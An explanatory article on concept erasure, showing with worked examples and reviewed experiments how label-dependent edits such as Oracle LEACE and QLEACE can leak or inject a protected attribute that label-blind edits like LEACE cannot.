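# When interventions conditioned on a protected attribute leak that attribute

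## How removing an attribute can reveal it

Many methods in statistics and machine learning aim to edit data so that nobody can predict a protected attribute, Z, from it. A lender may want to keep an applicant's sex or race out of an automated decision. A biologist may want to remove the effect each laboratory has on its measurements, which is unrelated to the disease under study. In concept erasure, researchers edit a neural network's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts a text or an image.

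Some of these edits use Z itself. The analyst looks up which group a record belongs to and applies a correction made for that group. The edited data can then have identical group averages and still reveal the group of every record. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) use the term "backfiring" for cases where a model predicts the attribute better from the edited data than from the original.

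### Two groups and a yes/no feature

Suppose two groups are the same size, and a binary feature is 1 for 50% of the records in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. Someone who sees only the feature does best by guessing group 1 when it is 1 and group 0 when it is 0. That guess is right for 50% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, or 55% of all records, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

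To remove even this small advantage, an analyst makes the two group averages equal. Group 0 averages 0.50 and group 1 averages 0.60, so the analyst adds 0.05 to every record in group 0 and subtracts 0.05 from every record in group 1, which moves both averages to 0.55.

| Group | Original value | Share of the group | Edited value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | −0.05 |
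| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.95 |

Both averages are now 0.55, and the correlation between feature and group is exactly zero. But the two groups no longer have any values in common. A record with 1.05 can only come from group 0, and a record with 0.95 can only come from group 1, so the accuracy of guessing a record's group from this feature rises from 55% to 100%.

The shift in the example is a method published by EleutherAI, an AI research group. They derived it for two balanced groups as the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the attribute, and warned that it can make the attribute easier for a nonlinear model to extract.

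The shift is a label-dependent edit, a transformation T(x, z) that needs the record's own value of the attribute when it is applied. A label-blind edit f(x) applies one rule to every record without looking at its group, though labels may have been used to choose the rule. For example, an analyst might use labels to find the column that differs most between the groups, then delete that column from every record. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) build a far more elaborate label-blind edit in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train a neural network on records whose attribute they know, but the part that does the erasing takes in only the record. One can tell the two kinds of edit apart by checking whether the edit could run on a new record whose group is unknown.

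### The leak in bits

Mutual information puts a number on how much a feature gives away. It starts from entropy, H(Z), the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone has seen the data. With two equally likely groups this is 1 bit, the answer to one yes/no question. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the data X. Mutual information is the difference between them, as Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it:

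I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

The mutual information between X and Z is zero exactly when they are independent, a basic property listed in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the subject. Zero mutual information is therefore a much stronger condition than zero correlation.

In the original data, a yes raises the probability of group 1 from 50% to about 54.5%, and a no raises the probability of group 0 to about 55.6%. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.993 bits, so the feature carries 0.007 bits of information about the group. After the edit, the feature determines the group and so carries the full 1 bit.

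That bit combines residual information, which was in the data before the edit and survived it, with injected information, which the edit added. Rounding an edited value to the nearest whole number recovers the original value, so all of the original 0.007 bits that the analyst meant to remove survive. The edit injected the other 0.993 bits.

A label-blind edit cannot do this. The reason is the data processing inequality, which in this setting says that for any fixed function f,

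I(f(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

Tulsiani's proof takes two steps. Someone who has X can compute f(X), so they learn nothing more about Z from f(X), and H(Z|X) = H(Z|X, f(X)). Taking X away cannot make them less uncertain about Z, so H(Z|X, f(X)) ≤ H(Z|f(X)). Subtracting each side from H(Z) gives the inequality. It also holds if f adds random noise, provided the noise is generated without reference to Z.

With a label-dependent edit, the argument fails at the first step. Someone who has X but not Z cannot compute T(X, Z), so the edited value may well give them new information. The inequality still applies to the pair (X, Z), but it only limits the information T(X, Z) carries about Z to what X and Z together contain, which is all the information there is about Z. In the example this limit is 1 bit, and the edit reaches it. Even the edit T(x, z) = z, which replaces each record with its group number, satisfies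 this bound.

An edit that depends on the label does not always leak it. If the feature followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups and only the centres differed, the same kind of shift would make the two curves identical, so the edited feature would carry no information about the group. The edit in the example leaks because a yes/no feature has only two possible values, and shifting each group by a different amount gives each group its own pair.

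Most real features fall between these extremes. Suppose test scores run from 0 to 100, and group 0 averages 50 while group 1 averages 60. If an edit moves each group five points to a shared average of 55, a score above 95 can only belong to group 0 and a score below 5 only to group 1. Few records may have such scores. Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect in images, where every pixel value lies within a fixed range, so the possible images fill a box. An edit specific to each class turns that box into a differently shaped box for each class. One pixel near its limit may reveal little about the class, but an image has thousands of pixels, and the evidence from them can add up.

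### What a linear predictor misses

The example passed its checks because comparing averages and measuring correlation are both linear tests. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant (b + Wx). In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that several conditions are equivalent: the groups have equal means, the features have zero covariance with the attribute, and no linear predictor of the attribute does better than one that always gives the same answer. The last condition assumes a convex loss, a way of scoring predictions in which the average penalty is never smaller than the penalty for the average prediction. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers are both convex. Equal means rule out a better linear predictor because any linear predictor then gives both groups the same average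 score, and varying individual scores around that average cannot lower the average penalty.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. On the edited data, a rule that assigns everything above 1.0 to group 0 and everything below it to group 1 is right for half of group 0 and all of group 1. Its overall accuracy is 75%, against 55% for the best possible rule before the edit. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) makes the general point with a model that always gives the correct answer a probability slightly above one half. The model has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy loss is almost as bad as that of blind guessing.

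A nonlinear predictor can still recover group membership from the edited values. The best straight line fitted to them is flat and explains none of the variance in group membership. The best quadratic curve explains about 1% of the variance, and the best cubic explains all of it, because the edited feature takes only four values and a cubic can pass through any four points. Quirke and Belrose prove a matching result for polynomials in general. Under a convex loss, a polynomial of degree N gains nothing from the features if the groups agree on all their moments up to order N, meaning the averages of the features, of their products in pairs, of their products in threes and so on. Equal means are therefore enough to defeat a linear predictor, but defeating a quadratic one also takes equal covariances. A label-dependent edit that matches means and covariances does not guarantee that the groups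 match on higher-order statistics, which include skewness, the edges of a feature's range, and exact repeated values such as 1.05.

Linear models can also become nonlinear in combination. Ravfogel and colleagues describe points in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that no linear predictor can separate the two groups. A classifier with four output classes can identify a point's quadrant, and a second simple classifier can then infer the group from the quadrant. They tested this on a language model's representations of short biographies, after a linear eraser had removed gender from the representations. Classifiers with four to eight output classes recovered gender perfectly. The researchers had trained the two stages together to recover gender, so the result shows what a determined adversary could extract. An ordinary classifier of professions might leak much less.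 The eraser was also label-blind, and it was never designed to remove the information it left behind.

Any claim that an attribute is protected has to specify which types of predictor the protection covers. Simai and colleagues write that nonlinear probes (small models trained to detect an attribute) readily recover it after linear erasure. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues protected representations against one type of nonlinear classifier and found that other types could still recover the attribute.

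Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence into a measure. Their version of mutual information counts only what a given family of predictors can use, and it does not obey the data processing inequality. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it until someone decrypts it.

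The inequality means that a label-blind edit cannot add information about the attribute, but such an edit can still make existing information usable by a weaker model. Suppose a second analyst subtracts the nearest whole number from each of the four edited values, using the same rule for every record. This leaves +0.05 for everyone in group 0 and −0.05 for everyone in group 1. A linear predictor, which was useless on the edited values, now predicts the group perfectly. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the subtraction.

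### Who can exploit the leak

An adversary, in this literature, is any person or model that predicts the attribute from the edited data, whether or not anyone means harm.

The adversary is often a model trained on the edited data for an unrelated purpose. Suppose a firm edits its personnel records in the way described above and then trains a model to predict promotions. If the two groups were promoted at different rates in the past, group membership helps the prediction, and training will tend to pick up any pattern in the records that lowers the loss, including the difference between 1.05 and 0.95. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, and a check of group averages will not catch it. A model whose training ended before the edit could not have learned what the new values mean, which is why EleutherAI suspects that its label-dependent eraser is most useful on models that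 will receive no further training.

A recipient of the data can do the same by inspection. They may know that the feature was a yes/no answer, see four values where there should be two, and work out what happened. They can then sort the records into the two groups without any labelled examples. To tell which group is which, they only need to know which one had the lower rate of yes answers, or recognise one person in the file.

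An edited column that reveals nothing on its own can still leak the attribute to a recipient who holds other data. Suppose the attribute and the feature are independent fair coin tosses, and the edit flips the feature for everyone in group 1. The edited column is still a fair coin toss in both groups, so it carries zero bits about the attribute, and a test of that column alone would find no leak. But a recipient who also has the original column can compare the two, and any record where they differ belongs to group 1. Tulsiani uses the same arithmetic to show that a third variable can raise the mutual information between two others from zero to one bit.

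Some of the cases below concern a diagnosis or class label instead of a legally protected trait. They belong here because the edit also uses Z and leaves a trace of it, but the harm is different. Suppose a researcher uses patients' diagnoses to correct their data, then trains a model to predict those diagnoses. The model scores well because it has learned to recognise the correction, so the leak looks like success. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so nobody can apply the correction, and the model loses the accuracy that depended on it.

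## Linear erasure with and without the label: LEACE and Oracle LEACE

The shift that revealed every record's group in the yes/no example is the simplest case of Oracle LEACE, a variant of LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Both methods make the group averages equal while changing the data as little as possible. Only Oracle LEACE uses a record's group label to change that record, so comparing the two methods shows the benefits and drawbacks of using the label.

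### How LEACE works

An analyst works out the LEACE formula from labelled data. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has the same variance and no two features are correlated.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened data covary with the attribute, and set every record to the overall average along them. With two groups there is only one such direction, the line through the two group averages.
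3. Undo the whitening, so that the remaining directions get their original scale back.

Written out, the edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the column space of W·Cov(X,Z), which contains the directions that covary with the attribute. Read from right to left, the formula centres the record, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, returns that part to its original scale and subtracts it from the original record.

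Any edit of the form Ax + b changes the covariance with the attribute from Cov(X,Z) to A·Cov(X,Z). It therefore removes the covariance exactly when A sends every column of Cov(X,Z) to zero, and LEACE meets this condition. By the averaging argument given earlier, when the covariance is zero, no linear predictor can do better under convex losses than one that ignores the features. *LEACE* also proves the converse. If the group averages still differ, a linear predictor that ignores the features can lower its cross-entropy by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ. For a continuous attribute, the theorem covers only squared error.

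Many matrices satisfy the condition, and the whitening step selects the one that changes the data least. In an example from the same paper, a feature X₁ and the attribute Z are independent coin tosses with values −1 and +1, and a second feature is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with the attribute. Setting X₂ to zero would remove that covariance, with an average squared change of 2 per record. LEACE halves this change to 1 by replacing X₂ with X₁, which is the part of X₂ that is independent of the attribute.

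In 2023 the researchers tested LEACE on BERT, a 2018 language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly narrowed from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. Even if the average representations of all men and all women are equal, those of male and female surgeons, for example, can still differ, and a classifier trained on the edited data can learn such differences. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a direct check for this kind of leak: fitting a separate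 linear probe within each class of the main task. The paper also reports results from a nonlinear probe, and it presents its own edits as matching others on linear leakage, with no guarantee of complete removal.

LEACE is most useful when the linear trace of an attribute is itself the problem. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied it to document embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems compare to find similar texts. Summaries of Swiss court cases had formed separate German and French clusters, which merged after LEACE was applied. The method helped more when the unwanted attribute lined up with the directions of greatest variation in the embeddings.

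### Deriving Oracle LEACE

If the analyst can also use each record's label while editing it, the task is to find, for each feature, the closest replacement that has zero covariance with the attribute. EleutherAI solved this with ordinary regression, predicting each feature from the attribute rather than the attribute from the features.

Regression splits a feature into a fitted part, which is a linear function of the attribute, and a residual, which has zero covariance with it. The residual (with the overall average added back) is also the closest such replacement. Any other candidate differs from the feature by the fitted part plus some further piece that is uncorrelated with the fitted part. Squared distances between uncorrelated pieces add up as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the further piece can only increase the total. The result is

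X' = X − Cov(X,Z)Var(Z)⁺(Z − E[Z])

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Taking the covariance of each side with Z gives Cov(X,Z) − Cov(X,Z), which is zero.

When the attribute is a group label, the regression's prediction for a record is simply the average of its group. Oracle LEACE therefore subtracts the average of the record's own group and adds the overall average. With two groups, and δ for the average of group 1 minus the average of group 0, the formula becomes

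X' = X + (P(Z=1) − Z)δ

If the groups are the same size, each moves half of δ towards the other, which explains the 0.05 in the yes/no example. If 90% of records belong to group 1, group 0 moves by nine tenths of δ and group 1 by one tenth. Whatever the proportions, the groups move by exactly δ relative to each other, so two records from different groups that had the same value before the edit end up δ apart.

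### What the analyst gains from the label

The advantage of using the label is clearest with a single feature. LEACE can only multiply the feature X by a number a and add a constant, so the result has covariance a·Cov(X,Z) with the attribute Z. If X and Z covary, a must be zero, and every record ends up with the same value. Oracle LEACE uses the label to shift every record in a group by the same amount, which preserves all the variation within the group.

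With more features the difference is less stark, and some algebra shows how the two methods are related. Let Ẑ be the best linear prediction of the attribute from the features. The LEACE formula can then be rewritten as

r(X) = X − Cov(X,Z)Var(Ẑ)⁺(Ẑ − E[Z])

This is the Oracle LEACE formula with the label replaced by a prediction of it. The prediction uses only the features, so the edit cannot add information about the attribute.

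Without the label, LEACE generally has to change the data more than Oracle LEACE does. With two groups, its average squared change is 1/R² times as large, where R² is the share of the variance in the attribute that the linear prediction explains. In the coin-toss example, X₂ − X₁ equals Z, so the prediction is perfect and the two edits are identical. In the yes/no example, R² is about 1%, and the average squared change is 99 times as large under LEACE. Using the label therefore reduces the edit most when the features carry little linear information about the attribute, which is also when a linear eraser has the least to remove.

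### A continuous example

Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1 in two groups of equal size. Group 0 has uniform density 1. Group 1 has density 2x, so its records become more common as x increases. The group means are 1/2 and 2/3.

Before any edit, the best guess of a record's group is group 1 if its value is above 0.5 and group 0 if it is below. This guess is right for half of group 0 and three quarters of group 1, or 62.5% of all records. Oracle LEACE adds 1/12 to each value in group 0 and subtracts 1/12 from each value in group 1.

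| | Original | LEACE | Oracle LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of group 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.583 only | 0.083 to 1.083 |
| Range of group 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.583 only | −0.083 to 0.917 |
| Average squared change | none | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the best single cutoff | 62.5% | 50% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy of the best guess of any kind | 62.5% | 50% | 63.9% |
| Information about the group | 0.078 bits | 0 bits | 0.132 bits |

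The two groups' ranges no longer coincide. Only group 0 has values above 0.917, and only group 1 has values below 0.083. Between 0.083 and 0.917, the best guess is group 0 up to 0.417 and group 1 above it. The full rule is still right for half of group 0 and is now right for 77.8% of group 1, so its overall accuracy rises to 63.9%.

Accuracy rises by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but the edit affects records unevenly. In the original data, no value above zero identified a record's group with certainty. After the edit, one record in six from group 0 and one in 36 from group 1 have values that no record in the other group has. These records make up almost 10% of the data, and anyone who knows the two groups' ranges can identify their group with certainty. Mutual information rises by about 70%, which reflects this change better than the accuracy does.

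An auditor who tried only single cutoffs would reach the opposite conclusion, because the best cutoff's accuracy drops from 62.5% to 58.3%. To exploit the leak, a model has to treat the two ends of the range differently from the middle, which a small neural network or a decision tree can do.

LEACE avoids the leak by setting the feature to 0.583 for every record, which also removes any other information the feature carried. Its average squared change is 11 times that of Oracle LEACE, which keeps 91% of the feature's variance.

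### Convex loss and accuracy

In the yes/no example, a single cutoff can exploit the leak. The rule "group 0 if x > 1, otherwise group 1" identifies the correct group for 75% of the edited records. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss.

A rule can be this accurate when the group averages are equal because the records it gets wrong lie farther from the cutoff, on average, than the ones it gets right. The rule is wrong about the quarter of records with the value 0.05, which lie 0.95 from the cutoff. It is right about the other three quarters. Most of those are at 0.95 or 1.05, only 0.05 from the cutoff, and the average distance among all correct records is about 0.32. There are three times as many correct records as wrong ones, but the wrong ones are on average three times as far away, so the two total distances cancel exactly, as they must when the group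 averages are equal.

Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake far more than it rewards a hesitant correct answer. A logistic model with a slope coefficient of 1, whose predicted probability crosses one half at x = 1, is right 75% of the time. Yet its loss is 1.08 bits per record, against 1 bit for a model that always predicts 50%. Training with cross-entropy therefore moves the slope towards zero, until the model ignores the feature. Methods that search for cutoffs directly avoid this problem. A decision tree can split first at x = 1, then separate the groups completely with two more splits.

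Even with zero covariance, such a cutoff can be arbitrarily close to 100% accurate. Suppose 99% of group 0 have the value 1 and 1% have the value −99, while 99% of group 1 have the value −1 and 1% have the value 99. Both groups average zero, so the guarantee holds, but a cutoff at zero is right 99% of the time. EleutherAI says Oracle LEACE ensures that no linear classifier can do better than chance, which is true of a classifier's convex loss but not of its accuracy.

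LEACE has the same gap because its theorem is the same. But LEACE edits the data without using the label, so the best possible guess of the label cannot be more accurate after the edit than it was on the original data. For the yes/no feature, that limit was 55%. Oracle LEACE has no such limit because it uses the label.

### The warning, and the case for frozen models

At the top of its post on Oracle LEACE, EleutherAI warns against training deep networks on data edited this way and recommends ordinary LEACE instead. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. The post gives no figures and does not name the datasets or networks, so readers can't tell how large or how common the effect was. Quirke and Belrose later published measurements for QLEACE, a related eraser that also equalises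 covariances.

Because of backfiring, the researchers suspected that Oracle LEACE is most useful for editing the activations (internal values) of a frozen model, which has finished training and cannot adapt to the edit. This argument is reasonable for injected information, but it does not cover residual information, which a frozen model may already be able to use.

No published experiment appears to have tested the suggestion directly by comparing how Oracle LEACE affects a frozen model and a model trained on the edited data. Several later studies test parts of the suggestion.

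The closest work is *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026). They imagine a company that runs a frozen image model and has to stop it from recognising certain classes, such as a person who has asked for deletion. The company edits the model's features and releases them, and a recipient may train a new classifier on them. One existing method they tested, POUR-P, removes the directions that the model's own classifier uses for the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, with one class to forget, the original classifier then recognised none of that class's test images, but a new linear classifier trained on the edited features recognised about 75% of them.

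Cai and colleagues also tested a mean shift similar to Oracle LEACE, but it shifts each forgotten class so that its mean matches another class's mean instead of the overall mean. They then trained detectors to distinguish moved records from unmoved ones and measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random moved record above a random unmoved one. Guessing gives 50%. Over 21 combinations of model, dataset and number of forgotten classes, a linear detector averaged 54.6% and a neural network with two hidden layers averaged 73.8%.

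That is the pattern EleutherAI warned about, but the edit in this experiment cannot have injected information about the label. The company has no labels for incoming images, so the edit uses the class that the frozen model predicts from the features, and it draws the replacement class at random. Whatever the neural network detected was therefore already in the original features. An edit that used the true labels could leak more.

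In the same study, ordinary LEACE left much of the class information in the features. A new linear classifier recognised 80.1% of records from the forgotten classes before LEACE and 22.8% after it. For a new neural network, the figures were 82.7% and 71.0%. LEACE adds no class information, and in that sense it is safe to use in any context, as EleutherAI's post says, but it may remove little of the information that a nonlinear model needs.

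Both results concern new classifiers. The evidence is mixed on whether a frozen network can get around an edit to its own activations. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE inside AION-1, a frozen network trained on astronomical data. They edited the output of the first of its 12 blocks to erase linear information about how spread out a galaxy's light is. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in this property before the edit and none after it. After the next attention layer, in the second block, a new probe explained 90.9%, against 91.2% in the unedited network, so the frozen network had restored almost all of the linear trace.

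The edit still had an effect. A probe for redshift, a proxy for a galaxy's distance, explained 86.5% of the variance at the end of the edited network, down from 91.8% without the edit. Erasing a direction chosen with shuffled labels lowered that figure by only 1.1 percentage points. So the network had made some use of the erased direction, and what it rebuilt did not fully replace it.

Because a single erasure might not last, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. The erasers are fitted in order, each on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Scrubbing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B, a frozen language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The frozen model depended on the linear trace of part of speech and could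 not rebuild enough of it to compensate.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for grammar. It scrubs syntactic features from a network and concludes that most of the syntax the network used for translation and parsing was linearly encoded, so nonlinear remnants should hardly matter. But it checks the removal with linear probes, which could not have detected such remnants.

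An informal test gives weak evidence to the contrary. In a comment on the LessWrong post *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents*, a reader describes removing the difference in means between two kinds of protein structure, helices and strands, from the activations of ESM-2, a protein model. A further edit aimed at the shapes of the two classes' distributions lowered the likelihood the model gave to the correct amino acids by 2%, so the model still seemed to be using those shapes. The comment has only one figure and no controls, but it concerns a mean-difference edit to a trained model, the setting EleutherAI had in mind. It suggests that such a model may go on using other differences between classes after their means are made equal.

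## Equalising class means and covariances in image data: QLEACE

Oracle LEACE equalises the group averages and leaves every other difference between the groups in place. QLEACE, or quadratic LEACE, also equalises their covariances, which describe how much each feature varies within a group and how the features vary together. Quirke and Belrose derived it to study how neural networks learn. They tested it on photographs, erasing the class label, such as "ship" or "frog", which did not need to be kept secret. They wanted to know whether a network could still learn to tell the classes apart without the simplest differences between them. Some networks learned to do this better from the edited images than from the originals.

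### Why a quadratic predictor can use covariances

Suppose each image has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). The two pixels match in 80% of class A images and 20% of class B images. Black and white are equally common at each pixel in both classes, so each pixel's mean is 0.5 in both. A linear predictor therefore has no difference in means to use, and LEACE would leave the images unchanged.

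A quadratic predictor can also use squares of features and products of two features. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and multiplies the results. The product is +0.25 when the pixels match and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages +0.15 in class A and −0.15 in class B. Guessing class A whenever the product is positive is right for 80% of images. Those averages are the covariances between the pixels, so defeating quadratic predictors requires equalising covariances as well as means.

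If every class has the same mean and covariance, a quadratic predictor gives every class the same average score. Under a convex loss, it therefore can't predict the class better than a constant predictor, by the same averaging argument given earlier for linear predictors.

Quirke and Belrose also extended LEACE's converse to quadratic predictors. Under cross-entropy and similar losses, if the classes still differ in their means or covariances, some quadratic predictor does better than one that gives every image the same output.

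### The map for each class

QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class. For class i, with mean mᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, it is

Tᵢ(x) = Σᵢ^(−½) (Σᵢ^½ S Σᵢ^½)^½ Σᵢ^(−½) (x − mᵢ) + m̄

where m̄ is the overall mean, S is the covariance matrix that all classes will share, and the power ½ denotes a matrix square root. The formula subtracts the class mean, stretches the data in some directions and shrinks them in others, then adds the overall mean. If A stands for the whole matrix in front of (x − mᵢ), the new covariance is AΣᵢA, which multiplies out to S. With a single feature, A is just the shared standard deviation divided by the class's own.

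Any choice of S would defeat a quadratic predictor. Quirke and Belrose chose the one that changes the data least, which solves

S = λ₁(S^½ Σ₁ S^½)^½ + … + λₖ(S^½ Σₖ S^½)^½

where λᵢ is the share of records in class i. Because S appears on both sides, they find it by repeated approximation.

The solution is the covariance matrix of a barycentre. The barycentre of a set of points is their centre of mass, which has the smallest average squared distance to them. Here each point is a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of one class, and the squared distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared change that turns one into the other. With one feature, the shared standard deviation is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. In the continuous example of the previous section, the two groups have standard deviations of 0.289 and 0.236, so QLEACE gives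 both groups 0.262.

QLEACE gives the smallest edit that equalises the class means and covariances, even though real images are not Gaussian. Changing one distribution into another always requires at least as large an edit as changing between Gaussians with the same means and covariances, and the QLEACE map achieves that minimum whatever the shape of the data. But unless the classes were Gaussian to begin with, their higher-order statistics can still differ afterwards.

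### How the edit slants the box

In the two-pixel example, QLEACE makes the pixels uncorrelated in both classes. For class A, it multiplies by 0.75 the variation in which both pixels brighten together, and by 1.5 the variation in which one brightens as the other darkens. For class B, it swaps the two multipliers.

| Original pixels | Edited, class A | Edited, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.125, 0.125 | −0.25, −0.25 |
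| 1, 1 | 0.875, 0.875 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.875, 0.125 |
| 0, 1 | −0.25, 1.25 | 0.125, 0.875 |

The two classes now have the same means and covariances. But no pair of pixel values occurs in both classes, so the edited pixels always identify the class. The best possible accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, and the mutual information from 0.28 bits to 1 bit. Even a cubic predictor would not detect the difference, because the classes first differ in averages of products of four deviations, such as the first pixel's deviation cubed times the second's.

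Real pixels can also be grey, so the possible two-pixel images fill a square whose corners are the four originals in the table. The map for each class turns this square into a rhombus. The long diagonals of the two rhombuses cross at right angles, and a third of each rhombus lies outside the other, so an edited image there can only have come from one class.

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the square becomes a box in 3,072 dimensions, and each rhombus becomes a slanted box (a parallelepiped). Quirke and Belrose suggest that a sufficiently expressive network can use these shapes to classify the images.

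Equalising covariances as well as means can leak less than equalising means alone. In the continuous example, the feature carries 0.100 bits about the group after QLEACE, against 0.132 bits after Oracle LEACE and 0.078 bits before any edit. About 8% of records have values that no record in the other group has, down from almost 10% under Oracle LEACE. The best possible guess of the group is right 60.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% on the original data, even though the edit has added information about the group.

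### Two variants meant to avoid the leak

The first alternative, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), is label-blind. After applying LEACE, it compares each class's covariance matrix with the average over all classes, finds the direction in which any class differs most from that average, and deletes that direction from every image. An analyst can recompute the covariances and repeat the step as often as needed. Quirke and Belrose show a sample image, a ship from the CIFARNet dataset, after deleting 15 directions.

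Like any label-blind edit, ALF-QLEACE cannot add information about the class, but its weakness is that it can only delete directions. In the two-pixel example, it might first remove the direction in which both pixels brighten together, leaving only the difference between them. That difference is zero for 80% of class A and 20% of class B, so all of the original information about the class survives. A second deletion would remove that information along with everything else in the image. Larger images can lose many directions without losing everything, but a quadratic predictor can still get information about the class unless the analyst deletes every direction in which the class covariances differ.

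The second alternative adjusts the pixel values directly. An optimisation algorithm starts from the original images and reduces three quantities at once: the differences between class means and the overall mean, the same differences for covariances, and the distance between each edited image and its original. It also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Quirke and Belrose tuned the balance between the three quantities until almost no quadratic information remained. The edited images still look much like the originals to people, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE both make images harder to recognise.

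Quirke and Belrose list the absence of backfiring among the gradient method's benefits. Their experiments support this, but the method does not guarantee it. The optimiser adjusts each image according to its class, so the edit could add information about the class to the image. Confining pixels to the valid range prevents out-of-range values from revealing the class, but two classes can still differ in many ways within that range.

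### The order in which networks learn

The image experiments test the distributional simplicity bias, a theory proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts a network in many small steps. Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that a network trained this way to classify inputs first exploits differences in low-order statistics, such as means, and uses higher-order statistics only later. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) works through the case of a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, in which statistics beyond means and variances begin to help only at the third order.

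Belrose, Quirke and three colleagues tested the theory in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They edited images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. They also generated artificial images that matched the low-order statistics of the training data but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks learned to classify these images early in training but later lost the ability, presumably because they had begun to rely on details that the artificial images lacked.

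The same order appears outside image classification. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) demonstrates it in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, and cites similar results for models that predict the next word. The reason is less certain. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks really favour unusually common patterns in their training data, and that natural data happen to contain many patterns that low-order statistics can describe.

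If the theory is right, a network should learn more slowly from images whose classes have equal means and covariances. It should also be slow to learn any class differences QLEACE injects, because these can only be in statistics above second order.

### What happened when networks trained on the edited images

Quirke and Belrose used three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFARNet (which Belrose's group introduced in 2024) and Street View House Numbers (SVHN). On all three, they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network, and LeNets, an early design that scans an image for local patterns. They trained two modern designs, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, only on CIFAR-10. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

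The main measure was prequential minimum description length (MDL). A network is trained on progressively larger portions of the training set, and its cross-entropy loss on validation images is recorded each time. The MDL is the area under the learning curve, which plots this loss against the number of training images. The name comes from a way of sending labels to someone who already has the images. Sender and receiver train the same model on the labels sent so far, and the better it predicts the next ones, the fewer bits the sender needs. A low MDL means a network learns the task from few examples.

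LEACE raised both the MDL and the final loss in every kind of network. Widening networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce the MDL, with or without the edit, so a lack of capacity does not seem to explain the effect.

QLEACE generally slowed learning in the plain feedforward networks even more. For ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss in the early epochs (passes through the training data) was higher with QLEACE than with any other eraser, so QLEACE would have looked like the most effective eraser if training had stopped after ten epochs. After about 16 epochs the loss dropped sharply, and both networks ended with a lower loss than they reached on unedited images.

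The simplicity bias predicts this delay for injected information. A preference for common patterns is harder to reconcile with the delay, since QLEACE injects information into every training image, but nobody has tested that preference as an explanation on these data.

Some very simple networks could also exploit the leak. Quirke and Belrose report backfiring in all of their two- and three-layer MLPs on CIFARNet, although the relevant figure's caption limits it to some network sizes. On CIFAR-10, however, QLEACE slowed MLPs more than LEACE did. A network that doesn't exploit the leak in one dataset may therefore exploit it in another.

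The clearest figures come from a version of CIFAR-10 in which the researchers first z-scored every pixel coordinate, rescaling it to have mean zero and variance one. Rescaling each coordinate separately changes the lengths of the box's sides but does not slant it, so the argument about slanted boxes still applies.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
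| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
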